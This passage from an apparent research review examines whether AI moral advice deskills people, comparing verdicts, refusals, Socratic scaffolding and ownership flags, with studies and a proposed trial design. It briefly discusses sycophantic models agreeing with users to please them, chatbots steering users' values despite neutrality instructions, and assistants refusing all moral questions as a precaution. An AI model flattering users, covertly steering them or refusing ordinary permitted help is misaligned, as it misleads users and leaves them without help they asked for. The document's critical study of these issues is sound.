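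The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's effect, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that already tempted them. Its errors lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points overall, or roughly 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it, assuming those people were otherwise typical. On this rough calculation, about two thirds of the people who followed the wrong advice would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, but the other third, still a large share, would have got it right.

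In the third experiment, participants relied less on the chatbot if they earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. If the feedback caused most of the difference, reliance on moral advice would be harder to reduce, because nobody promptly tells an employee whether reporting a colleague was right.

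The experiments offer limited evidence about deskilling, which they were not designed to detect. In the second and third experiments, everyone also faced one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series. Participants with no time pressure and no bonus solved it 46.9% and 42.4% of the time, respectively, which is similar to the rate among people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. The samples differed, and some participants got this puzzle before they had used the chatbot, but there is no sign that a few minutes of heavy reliance made anyone worse at thinking alone.

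### Doctors without their AI

The most cited evidence that people perform worse without AI after using it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

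The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the first period and 22.4% of 648 in the second. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years of experience.

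The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study had no comparison group that went without AI throughout, so trends over time, a changing mix of patients or seasonal differences could also explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones.

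Even if AI did cause the drop, the study shows only the second kind of decline. The doctors were still using the software on other days, and nobody tested whether they would recover if it were removed permanently. They may have lost some ability to spot adenomas, or they may just have searched less carefully because they were used to having help. Someone who has only become careless can presumably recover faster than someone who has lost the skill.

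*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that tracks adenoma detection.

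| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was still above its original level after they lost the AI, but by then their patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding a polyp more likely. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, neither group of doctors was detectably better or worse than before.

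The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian trial included so few doctors that a drop of about 5 points among the experienced ones remains possible, which is nearly as large as the Polish drop. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it much, so their skill had little reason to decline. One researcher, Yuichi Mori, worked on both studies, so the results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

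The Norwegian trial is mildly reassuring about learners, but it had no comparison group of inexperienced doctors who practiced without AI. The inexperienced doctors' examinations in the third phase came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, and doctors who practiced without AI for that long might have improved. A skill that stays level when it should have grown is also a kind of loss, and it is the kind Vallor's argument predicts for beginners.

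Colonoscopy is very different from deciding whether to report a colleague. The software points to a spot on a screen, and a laboratory can later confirm what the spot was. If using the software weakens any skill, it is the skill of noticing, whereas an AI adviser mostly takes over the weighing of considerations. The studies make it plausible that people can become worse at a task they share with an AI, even after decades of experience, but we can't infer from them how likely this is with moral judgment.

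### Few direct tests

There is still little research on how AI affects thinking in general. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers, less than 4%, were about AI. These mostly concerned abilities such as critical thinking and creativity, and relied heavily on self-reports. The other 563 dealt with older technologies such as smartphones and social media.

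The review set out to collect evidence of harm, so reluctance to look for it can't explain the low number. But its initial searches ended in August 2025, and its method favored papers with many links to others, so it will have missed recent work. It gives no separate figure for moral deskilling, but direct evidence on that is probably even scarcer, since much of the discussion is philosophical argument.

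A direct test would measure how well people reason about new moral cases, without AI, after weeks or months of using it. The two-week follow-ups by Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues came closest, but they measured whether people's views had changed. Views can change without reasoning getting better or worse, so these results are not evidence for or against deskilling.

### Moral judgment may not fade like other skills

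Hovd doubts that soldiers need war to develop the moral skills they use in it. Vallor's model of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who came upon his own army's massacre of villagers at My Lai in 1968 and landed between the fleeing civilians and the advancing troops. Hovd points to Thompson's life before Vietnam. His family valued integrity and denounced racism in segregated Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church. Thompson seems to have brought much of his moral skill to the war.

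If moral skill carries over like this, someone who asks an assistant about every problem at work can still stay in practice at home. People also make many small moral judgments they would never ask a chatbot about, such as whether to interrupt a friend or tell a white lie about a haircut. By contrast, a doctor using detection software has the software's help throughout the search. On this view, ordinary users of AI advice give up only a small part of their practice.

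This is a good reply to Vallor's worry about weapons, but a weaker one when the worry is about a general-purpose assistant. Drones take over decisions only in war, whereas people can ask the same chatbot about an expense report, a sister's wedding and a neighbor's fence, so a heavy user could lose practice in all these areas at once.

Philosophers also dispute whether virtues are skills. Birondo's *Aristotle and Expertise* discusses Matt Stichter's case that they are, which many virtue theorists resist, apparently following Aristotle. If Stichter is right, research on how other skills fade is directly relevant. If he is wrong, people might become slower or clumsier at weighing considerations but still care just as much about doing right. Vallor herself says that virtue takes more than skill, including a concern for what is good.

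If people who had used AI advice only for problems at work still handled new work problems well without it, that would support Hovd's reply. It would support Vallor if they had become worse at work problems but not at family disputes.

Hovd thinks ethical deskilling is more likely to come from changes in institutions than from individuals losing their abilities. For example, a company that licenses an ethics assistant might stop paying the personnel officer whom employees used to consult. Even if the employees' judgment were as good as ever, the company would handle the next padded expense claim worse.

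### Advice may teach

Beginners need someone to learn from, and an assistant that explains its verdicts might fill that role. Vallor doubts that machines can be models of virtue, because they work so differently from people, but she was thinking of weapons that react in a fraction of a second. A chatbot's explanation is much more like a human adviser's. She also suggests using AI to point out morally important features of a situation, or to tell soldiers how well their habits fit their ideals, and thinks this could improve their moral skills.

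The nearest evidence again comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had AI support during their initial training went on to perform better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But the study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for much of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues expected the benefit of AI to last after it was removed, but found no sign that it did. Marking a polyp on a screen is rather like giving a verdict without reasons, which may be why it taught the doctors little.

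Giving reasons with advice may not be enough to teach moral skill. In the trolley experiments, people followed advice as readily without an argument as with one, so some may not have taken in the argument at all. To show that advice teaches, researchers would have to find that people who had discussed padded taxi fares with an assistant later did better on their own with a case it hadn't mentioned, such as rounded-up mileage. If explanations produced this improvement and bare verdicts didn't, that would also support Hills's claim that understanding matters more than having the answer.

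### Freed attention may build other skills

Automation has often removed one skill and let people develop another. Vallor notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource that people could save for the decisions that need it most. For example, an employee who lets an AI assistant settle the tone of an email to a colleague might have more patience left for dealing with that colleague.

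Vallor is less hopeful about AI. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she warns that technical, political and economic conditions may break the historical pattern in which automation eventually leads to new and richer work. Filing clerks could move up to tasks that required judgment, but it is harder to say what people would move up to if machines took over the judgment too.

People may also be making the easy moral decisions themselves and handing over the hard ones, which they would learn most from. They rarely need an assistant to tell them to return a lost wallet, but they do ask about a marriage or a quarrel with a parent. One person who donated chat records to Cheng and colleagues turned to AI for decisions mainly when stressed, though this person may not be typical.

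The reply could still be right for people who use the saved time well. Studies could test this by checking whether regular users of AI advice think harder about the questions they keep for themselves, or judge them better, or whether they mostly spend the time on routine tasks such as email, which would count against the reply.

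## Whether assistants should withhold verdicts, guide reflection or flag ownership

Developers who worry that verdicts cost people practice, or let them shrug off responsibility, could have their assistants answer differently. Suppose the employee has described the padded taxi rides and dinners and asks, "Should I report this?" The assistant could reply in at least four ways:

| Type of answer | What the assistant writes |
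|---|---|
| Verdict with reasons | "Yes. Claiming for rides and dinners that never happened is theft, and everyone else's budget pays for it. Liking someone doesn't oblige you to cover for them." |
| Refusal | "I can't tell you what's right. This is a moral decision, and you need to make it yourself." |
| Scaffolding | "How sure are you that the rides and dinners never happened? Have you thought about talking to your colleague first? What would losing this job do to them? How would you want people to treat you if you had done this?" |
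| Verdict with an ownership flag | "Yes, report it, because it's theft. But the decision is yours, and so are the consequences. If your colleague loses the job, your report will be part of the reason." |

An assistant that refuses withholds both its verdict and its help, while one that guides the employee's reflection withholds only the verdict. An assistant that flags ownership gives both, and the flag is meant to stop the employee from treating the assistant as the one who decided.

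### Why an assistant might withhold its verdict

People adopt verdicts easily. In the trolley experiments, they followed verdicts about as often without reasons as with them, so giving reasons may not make the employee examine a verdict more closely. People can also adopt the adviser's moral outlook, as they did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. A company that gives its assistant a moral outlook may therefore pass it on to millions of people who never chose it.

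The verdict may also depend on choices unrelated to the colleague, such as how the model is asked. van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied both the story and the way they asked models for a verdict, and the way of asking changed more verdicts than any change to the story. Developers make many such choices, which the employee usually doesn't see, including whether the model must pick from a list of labels or can answer freely, and whether it gives its verdict before or after its explanation. A refusal avoids these problems because it gives the employee no verdict to copy.

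### What refusing would cost

A policy of refusing works only if the model can tell which questions are moral. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* raises the objection that a model trained to decline may fail to recognize a moral problem. A trolley problem is easy to recognize, but an employee might only ask for help wording an email to personnel about odd expense claims. An assistant that writes the email without comment has helped report the claims, and the employee may take its silence as a sign that there was nothing to think about.

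If a developer made the assistant refuse anything with moral content as a precaution, the assistant would have little left to do, because moral considerations come up in questions about wills, job references, childcare and the care of aging parents. Some people who asked Claude for guidance said they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so a refusal might leave them with no advice.

Neutrality can also mislead people when one answer is clearly wrong. Suppose the employee asks whether it's all right to pad their own claims, since the colleague got away with it. If the assistant lists considerations on both sides, it treats this as an open question. The employee may read the list as approval, as people often did with the neutral replies that researchers considered for the sycophancy experiments.

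Enoch's argument for moral deference applies here too. If a plain "no" would stop the employee from stealing, withholding it protects the employee's independence but harms the people paying for the padded claims, who have no say in how the employee gets advice.

### Questions can steer too

Scaffolding can still steer the employee, although it seems to avoid both sets of problems by helping without judging the case. All four questions in the scaffolding answer give the employee a reason to hold back. None of them is about who pays for the claims, or whether someone who claims for invented dinners will do it again. An employee who answered the questions honestly would probably lean towards speaking to the colleague privately, and could sincerely say that the assistant had never told them what to do.

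I wrote those questions to lean one way, but a model may lean without anyone intending it.

 

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults and three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability wonders whether to move out. Participants wrote advice for each person and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend an action, advocate a value or settle the matter. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma.

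The questionnaire describes a series of people, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble each one. The researchers averaged the ratings for personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and concern for others. They then compared how much this score had changed in each group since the first dilemma. In an invented example, the score rises from −0.80 to −0.40 among people who talked to a model and from −0.80 to −0.75 among those who read the summary. The effect of the conversation would then be 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 points.

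The actual effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.43 points across the three models, all of which moved people towards personal values. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the effect had almost disappeared. That is reassuring about lasting influence, but people often act during or straight after a conversation. The employee could file the report, or decide to keep quiet, while the shift was strongest.

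The experiment doesn't show whether the shift changed what people advised, because the researchers didn't score their recommendations. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but their advice didn't become detectably more alike. The study also didn't test a human thinking partner, so ten minutes with a friend might have had a similar effect. Still, an instruction to stay neutral clearly wasn't enough to make the conversation neutral, and participants' opinions of the assistant didn't predict whose values had shifted.

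Someone could also use questions to steer people deliberately. The persuasive chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment presented itself as a neutral coach and used questions as part of its approach, and it still changed people's moral ratings.

One way to reduce this problem is to let users choose the direction. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes a chatbot that would normally decide when to change the subject without telling the user. The modified version tells the user what pattern it has noticed, asks what they make of it, and offers several ways to continue, such as exploring their feelings and values. It never reveals which direction it would have chosen. In the expense case, it might point out that the employee had written a lot about the colleague's troubles and nothing about the company's money, and ask whether that was deliberate. This makes the steering easier to see, but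 the software still decides which patterns to mention and which options to offer.

### The Socratic assistant

Philosophers proposed scaffolding several years before ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) compares three ways of using AI to make people more moral.

In the first, which they call exhaustive enhancement, the machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow, and that its designers could make mistakes. They also doubt that a computer could detect morally important facts nobody had prepared it for. Even if it could, they think people would lose their moral skills, and moral progress would stop because nobody would challenge the machine's values.

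The second is the kind of adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu propose, which applies the user's own principles. Lara and Deckers think this still leaves the user too passive. Once the employee has entered some principles, they only have to accept or reject the result, and they don't need to understand how it follows from those principles. If the machine broke down, the employee might judge no better than before using it. The adviser also gives people little reason to question the principles they started with.

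In the third approach, which Lara and Deckers favor, the user always has the first and last word. The employee proposes an answer, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the employee decides what to do about them. The assistant would have six functions, which might work like this in the expense case:

- **Facts:** It asks what evidence the employee has that the dinners never took place.
- **Concepts:** It asks whether "padding" means inventing a dinner or rounding up a taxi fare, and whether both count as theft.
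- **Logic:** It points out that the employee excuses the colleague because "everyone does it" but rejected the same excuse from a manager.
- **Plausibility:** It explains how the main ethical theories treat such cases, and mentions when the employee's view is far from common sense.
- **Personal limitations:** It warns that the employee has slept badly or hasn't eaten, which can impair judgment.
- **Action:** Once the employee has decided, it suggests how to carry out the decision.

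Lara and Deckers took some inspiration from older teaching software. One program was about Dax Cowart, a severely burned man who insisted that his doctors stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and others, and periodically asked the user whether to grant his request. After each answer, it presented information and perspectives that might change the user's mind. The scaffolding answer in the expense case is quite different, because it asks four questions at once and never asks the employee to commit to a view.

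Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent the assistant from favoring particular values, but this is probably unrealistic. An assistant that speaks up whenever the user departs from common sense favors common sense, and the experts who define concepts such as guilt for the software will have moral views of their own. The check on personal limitations would require the assistant to monitor the user's body and surroundings, and many people would rather make the occasional decision while tired than let a chatbot track their sleep and hormones.

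Asking users to give their view first can also backfire if the model is sycophantic. If the employee says they are inclined to let the matter go, the model may agree just to please them. The employee could avoid this by writing down a view and keeping it private until the assistant has replied. They would still be judging the matter for themselves first.

Later proposals develop the same idea. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teaching, but only if it aimed to strengthen their capacity to decide for themselves. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes several Socratic assistants, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. Users would then depend less on one company's outlook, although they might keep returning to whichever assistant they found most agreeable.

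### Trials of guided reflection

The largest recent trial of such an assistant concerned politics rather than personal moral choices. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others spent the time answering similar questions alone in writing, and the rest spent it watching an unrelated video.

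A language model then scored the messages in each discussion for qualities such as how well people justified their positions and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the chatbot made no detectable difference in groups where everyone was on the same side.

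This is good evidence that questions from an AI can improve what people do next without it, at least on the same subject and within the same half hour. But the same model, Gemma 4, both questioned the participants and scored their discussions, so people who had picked up its way of arguing may have scored better for that reason. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which makes a serious bias less likely.

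The people who reflected alone had discussions no better than those of people who had watched a video, and their opinions became slightly more extreme. An assistant that refuses to advise the employee and tells them to decide alone may therefore leave them rehearsing the view they already had. But the effect on extremity was small, and the employee might talk to a friend instead.

The chatbot also seemed to change people's minds. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, total change was about the same in all three conditions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. But the discussion may have corrected any steering, and people who ask an assistant for moral advice usually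 have no group discussion afterwards.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) is more directly relevant to moral skill. It reports on small groups that discussed the ethics of design decisions with AI agents and role-played. Participants' scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. The gain in awareness is especially notable because people can't ask for advice about a problem they haven't noticed.

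These effects are very large, but they come from surveys before and after the training, so they may partly reflect what participants thought the training was supposed to do. The AI may also have been unnecessary. One participant said that "just having the chance to discuss ethics" had raised their awareness, and an ordinary seminar could also provide that chance.

*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) tested a chatbot on big life decisions, such as whether to adopt a child, care for a relative or end a relationship. The chatbot adapted its questions to what each person had and hadn't considered. A baseline chatbot pushed everyone towards analysis, whereas this one drew out language that combined analysis with feelings and intuitions. People also felt that it supported more complete reflection. That could help someone who has only listed pros and cons, but it doesn't guarantee a better decision, or a fairer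 one for the relative or partner.

### Getting models to give fewer verdicts

Ordinary assistants don't behave like these specially designed chatbots, so Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of making them leave more to the user. They call a response "oracular" if it directly supplies an interpretation, decision or script. Telling someone to do a PhD is oracular, even with supporting facts, but describing PhD programs or helping the person reflect is not.

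The first method adds a description of the user's goal to the prompt. Models gave oracular responses less often when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, and more often when told that the user wanted a fast answer. Saying that the user wanted to learn also reduced oracular responses, but by less. Asking models to think about the user's long-term goals didn't work.

The researchers also let models choose among the three goals. The commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic selected a fast answer as the user's goal 49 to 58% of the time, while four small open models did so at most 8% of the time. This difference may help explain why the commercial models gave more verdicts.

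The second method is further training, which Cheng and colleagues tried on the small open models. They collected 6,821 prompts that had received oracular responses and had another model write a less oracular response to each. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Retraining reduced the frequency of oracular responses about as much as prompting did.

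Both methods lowered the quality scores that a separate model gave the responses, and the models that became least oracular scored lowest. The lower scores may not mean the responses were worse for users, because the retrained models asked more clarifying questions and the scoring model gives higher scores to answers that are immediately helpful. A developer who trains on such scores would undo the change.

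In the crowdworker preference test, 198 people each compared ten pairs of responses. Those who simply picked their preferred response chose the retrained model's response 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those who imagined that they wanted to reason for themselves and develop their own interpretation.

Both figures are close to half. The 53% is only just statistically significant, and the test appears to treat ten choices by the same person as if they came from ten people, so the preference may not be real. The 46% is still encouraging, because it suggests that many people don't mind a less direct answer even when nobody has given them a reason to want one. But the crowdworkers were judging answers to other people's questions, many of which weren't moral. Someone worried about a moral problem of their own may be less patient with a reply that asks how they feel about it.

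### Ownership flags

With an ownership flag, the assistant gives the employee a verdict and reminds them that they are the one acting on it. Bandura's account of displacement gives some reason to think this could work. Milgram's experimenter accepted full responsibility, but here the assistant tells the employee that the responsibility is theirs, which should make it harder for them to treat the assistant as the responsible party.

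The die-roll, trolley and sycophancy experiments didn't test ownership flags, and the indirect evidence from warnings and disclosures is not very encouraging. In the die-roll experiment, people who knew that an AI had written the advice followed it as much as those who didn't. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a writing assistant favored one side of a debate, and warnings didn't reduce its influence on people's attitudes. But both findings are about persuasion. A flag could make the employee feel more responsible for reporting without making them less convinced that it's right.

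Flagging ownership may not increase people's sense of responsibility much on average, because those who received advice in the die-roll experiment already assigned roughly 70% of the responsibility to themselves. A flag would matter most for the minority who assigned most of it to the adviser, but they may also be the most motivated to ignore it.

Holding people accountable may work better than reminding them that they are accountable. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, money and immediate feedback made people about twice as likely to reject a chatbot's wrong answers. A sentence at the end of an answer provides neither, but it could prompt the employee to imagine explaining the report to the colleague face to face. That might make the employee feel more accountable than a general statement about consequences would.

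The wording probably matters a great deal. If every answer ended with "the decision is yours", users would soon stop reading it. A flag that mentions the colleague's job at least gives the employee something to think about. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* suggests a related approach for high-stakes situations, in which the assistant points out how important the decision is and asks whether the person is approaching it well, for example whether they should involve more people or look for more information. This suggestion is informed opinion based on comparing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini's answers in imagined scenarios with the advice the writer hoped for, and it has not been tested there.

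In the expense case, such an answer might say, "Your colleague could lose their job over this. Have you seen the receipts?" This acts partly as a flag and partly as scaffolding. It also gives the employee something useful to check before acting, whereas a reminder that the decision is theirs may only make them feel worse.

Making people feel worse is sometimes a serious harm. A woman who has agreed with her father's doctors to stop a hopeless treatment doesn't need a chatbot to tell her that she is responsible for the consequences. If Danaher is right that people sometimes benefit from being relieved of responsibility in tragic choices, attaching a reminder of responsibility to every moral answer would take that relief away from those who most deserve it.

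#### Whom the flag protects

A flag may also do more for the company than for the user. A lawyer might want an assistant to say "The consequences are yours" after every recommendation. If the assistant has wrongly said that a first offense only brings a warning, the flag doesn't correct the mistake, but it gives the developer a reason to blame the employee, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and failed. Another company might argue instead that its chatbot had told the customer to take responsibility. Whatever a court decided, the moral argument would be weak, because when a chatbot's false statement encourages an employee to file a report, the employee can be responsible for filing it while the developer is responsible for the statement.

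A fairer flag would also say how the assistant's advice could be wrong. For example, "I've only heard your side, and I could be wrong about your company's rules. It's worth checking both before you decide, because you're the one who will be making the accusation." If an AI company puts flags on every legal and medical answer but never uses them when someone is about to send a furious message to their sister, the flags are probably there mainly for the company's benefit.

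### What companies say their assistants should do

In August 2025, OpenAI announced a policy close to scaffolding. It said that if a user asks, for example, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI said that new behavior for high-stakes personal decisions was coming soon.

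It's unclear whether this policy covers the expense case, because the stakes are high mostly for the colleague, and the announcement was about helping users with personal challenges. The policy also needs exceptions, because some personal questions have clear answers. If the user asked whether to hit the boyfriend, the assistant should say no rather than list pros and cons.

OpenAI sets out its broader rules in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say the Spec covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics and default standards of honesty, among other things. They also present tests of how well models follow the Spec, and say that OpenAI keeps revising it as it receives feedback and finds new cases.

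Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, called a constitution. The scale researchers used to rate Claude's conversations for signs of disempowerment also favors scaffolding, but it isn't guidance on how Claude should answer a particular question.

Models may also behave differently than a company's announcements suggest. When Cheng and colleagues compared several recent models on the same personal questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave oracular responses more often than any other model family. Because the questions included many everyday ones as well as high-stakes decisions, this doesn't show that OpenAI broke its policy. But it means that a statement about breakups is a poor guide to how directly a model answers other questions.

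### Which answer suits which case

#### Clear and contested questions

In the expense case, claiming for a dinner that never happened is clearly wrong, and almost certainly against the company's rules. But sensible people would disagree about whether to go straight to personnel or talk to the colleague first. The verdict with reasons combines the two questions. It gives good reasons for thinking that the colleague did something wrong, then recommends a report as if that were the only possible response.

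An assistant could instead say plainly that the claims are dishonest, because neutrality on that point would mislead the employee. It could then use scaffolding for the question of what to do about them, which the employee would still have to judge, whereas a refusal would help with neither question.

People may also find verdicts on settled rules easier to accept. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of AI systems that uphold moral rules others have already set. Participants rated AI more favorably than humans in this role, apparently because they thought it had no ulterior motives. Earlier research found that people generally resist letting AI make moral decisions. The studies were about organizations enforcing rules, not individuals seeking advice, and people's approval doesn't show that an AI applies the rules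 correctly.

It is difficult to decide which moral questions are settled. Lara and Deckers point out that widespread nineteenth-century views about slavery and the role of women are now unacceptable. An assistant built then to give firm verdicts wherever most people agreed would have given some appalling ones. This is a reason for assistants to explain even their most confident verdicts, so that users can challenge the reasoning, but it isn't a good reason to withhold verdicts on fraud.

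#### Urgent decisions

Scaffolding takes time, which people don't always have. Suppose the colleague has asked the employee to approve the false claims within the hour. The assistant should tell the employee not to sign. The case is clear as well as urgent, and refusing today leaves the employee free to choose between a report and a private conversation tomorrow.

Urgent questions without a clear answer are harder. The assistant could reasonably recommend whatever step is easiest to undo, such as keeping a copy of the claims, and leave its own questions for later. If someone is in immediate danger, the assistant should say what to do first and skip the ownership flag, which could make a frightened person hesitate.

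#### What the user wants

People who ask for help with a moral judgment nearly always ask for a verdict, so an assistant that always gave them what they literally requested would hardly ever use scaffolding. Ignoring the request, however, would mean teaching adults who hadn't asked for a lesson, some of whom have already thought about the question for weeks and want another opinion.

People's general preferences are more mixed than the phrasing of their questions suggests. Of the 52 people who donated their chat records to Cheng and colleagues, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgment. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and only six leaned towards being told what to do. They answered after seeing how often they had asked AI to decide for them, which may have pushed them towards more independent answers.

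The simplest solution may be for the assistant to ask, "Do you want my opinion now, or would you rather work through it first?" The employee could choose an opinion tonight and questions next time, or set a standing preference while calm and override it in an emergency. Asking would slow the conversation slightly, and tired users would probably choose the opinion most of the time. If someone asks every evening who was right in that day's argument, the assistant could offer questions first and still give its opinion if the person wants it.

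## How to test the effects of an assistant's answers

A developer choosing between verdicts, questions and ownership flags needs to know how each affects people with a real decision to make. A randomized trial can measure this because only chance decides who gets which kind of answer. Conversation records can't isolate the effect of the answers, since people who ask for verdicts may differ in many ways from people who ask for help thinking.

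The closest existing trial, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants decided after a live text chat with ChatGPT, after one with another participant, or without advice. They gave an average of £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, differences that could be due to chance. But with only about 140 people per group, the results are compatible with AI advice doing anything from cutting donations by £10 to raising them by £1. The trial also compared sources of advice, so it can't show what different styles of answer would do.

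### Five groups

Researchers could recruit adults who must soon make a moral decision that affects someone else, such as whether to report a colleague or apologize to a sister. They should exclude emergencies and cases of abuse, where withholding advice could be dangerous. Finding enough participants would require screening many people. In their live-chat experiment on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues screened out 881 of 1,713 people, mostly for lack of a suitable conflict, even though they accepted conflicts that were already over.

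Everyone describes the problem and says which way they are leaning. A computer then assigns them at random to one of five groups:

- **No AI:** They write about the decision alone for 20 minutes.
- **Human adviser:** They chat by text with a trained person, who gives a verdict with reasons.
- **AI verdict:** They chat with an assistant that does the same.
- **AI scaffolding:** The assistant asks questions and raises considerations but gives no verdict.
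- **Flagged AI verdict:** The assistant gives a verdict with reasons and adds an ownership flag.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AI verdict and no AI | What does a verdict change, compared with thinking alone? |
| AI verdict and human adviser | Would a person who gave verdicts have had the same effect? |
| Scaffolding and AI verdict | What changes if the assistant helps but keeps its verdict to itself? |
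| Flagged verdict and AI verdict | Does the flag make any difference? |
| Scaffolding and no AI | Is guided reflection better than reflecting alone? |

The AI groups should differ only in the feature under test. The flagged verdict can be the ordinary verdict with a sentence or two added, and the scaffolding should raise the same considerations that the verdict gives as reasons. Otherwise, one group might do better only because it was given better arguments. In the trolley experiments, removing the argument made no difference, but *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted badly justified moral advice from an AI.

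The group advised by humans is the hardest to run. In Maier and colleagues' study, human advisers wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for ChatGPT. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had truthfully told them so. Trained advisers would write more, and a short video greeting would convince participants that their adviser is human.

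A single conversation is unlikely to affect anyone's moral skill. Participants should take at least one moral question a week to their assigned source for eight weeks, while people in the no-AI group write about their questions on their own.

### What to measure

#### Judgment and felt responsibility

The simplest measure is how far people's views move. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version called weight of advice. If the employee's support for reporting starts at 40 out of 100, the adviser's is 90 and the employee ends at 65, the employee has moved 25 of the 50 points between them, a weight of 0.5. But moving towards advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and scaffolding offers no position to move towards. The trial should therefore record the change itself and use the later measures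 to judge whether it was good.

People also need a way to say they are undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for accuracy. If an assistant's verdicts have this effect on moral questions, a form that forces everyone to choose would hide it.

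To measure felt responsibility, researchers can ask every group "How responsible are you for the results of your decision?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The die-roll experiment's scale divided responsibility between participant and adviser, so it would make no sense to people without an adviser. Guilt needs a separate question because people can feel less responsible without feeling much less guilty.

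Asking participants how responsible they feel right after the conversation could spoil the test, because the question itself may remind them that the decision is theirs. Researchers could ask a random half of each group at that point, and everyone after they have acted. People who have just read "the decision is yours" may also repeat it without feeling any more responsible. As a check, participants could write a short account of how they reached the decision, and coders who don't know which group each person was in could count phrases such as "I decided" and "it told me to".

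#### Reasons and conduct

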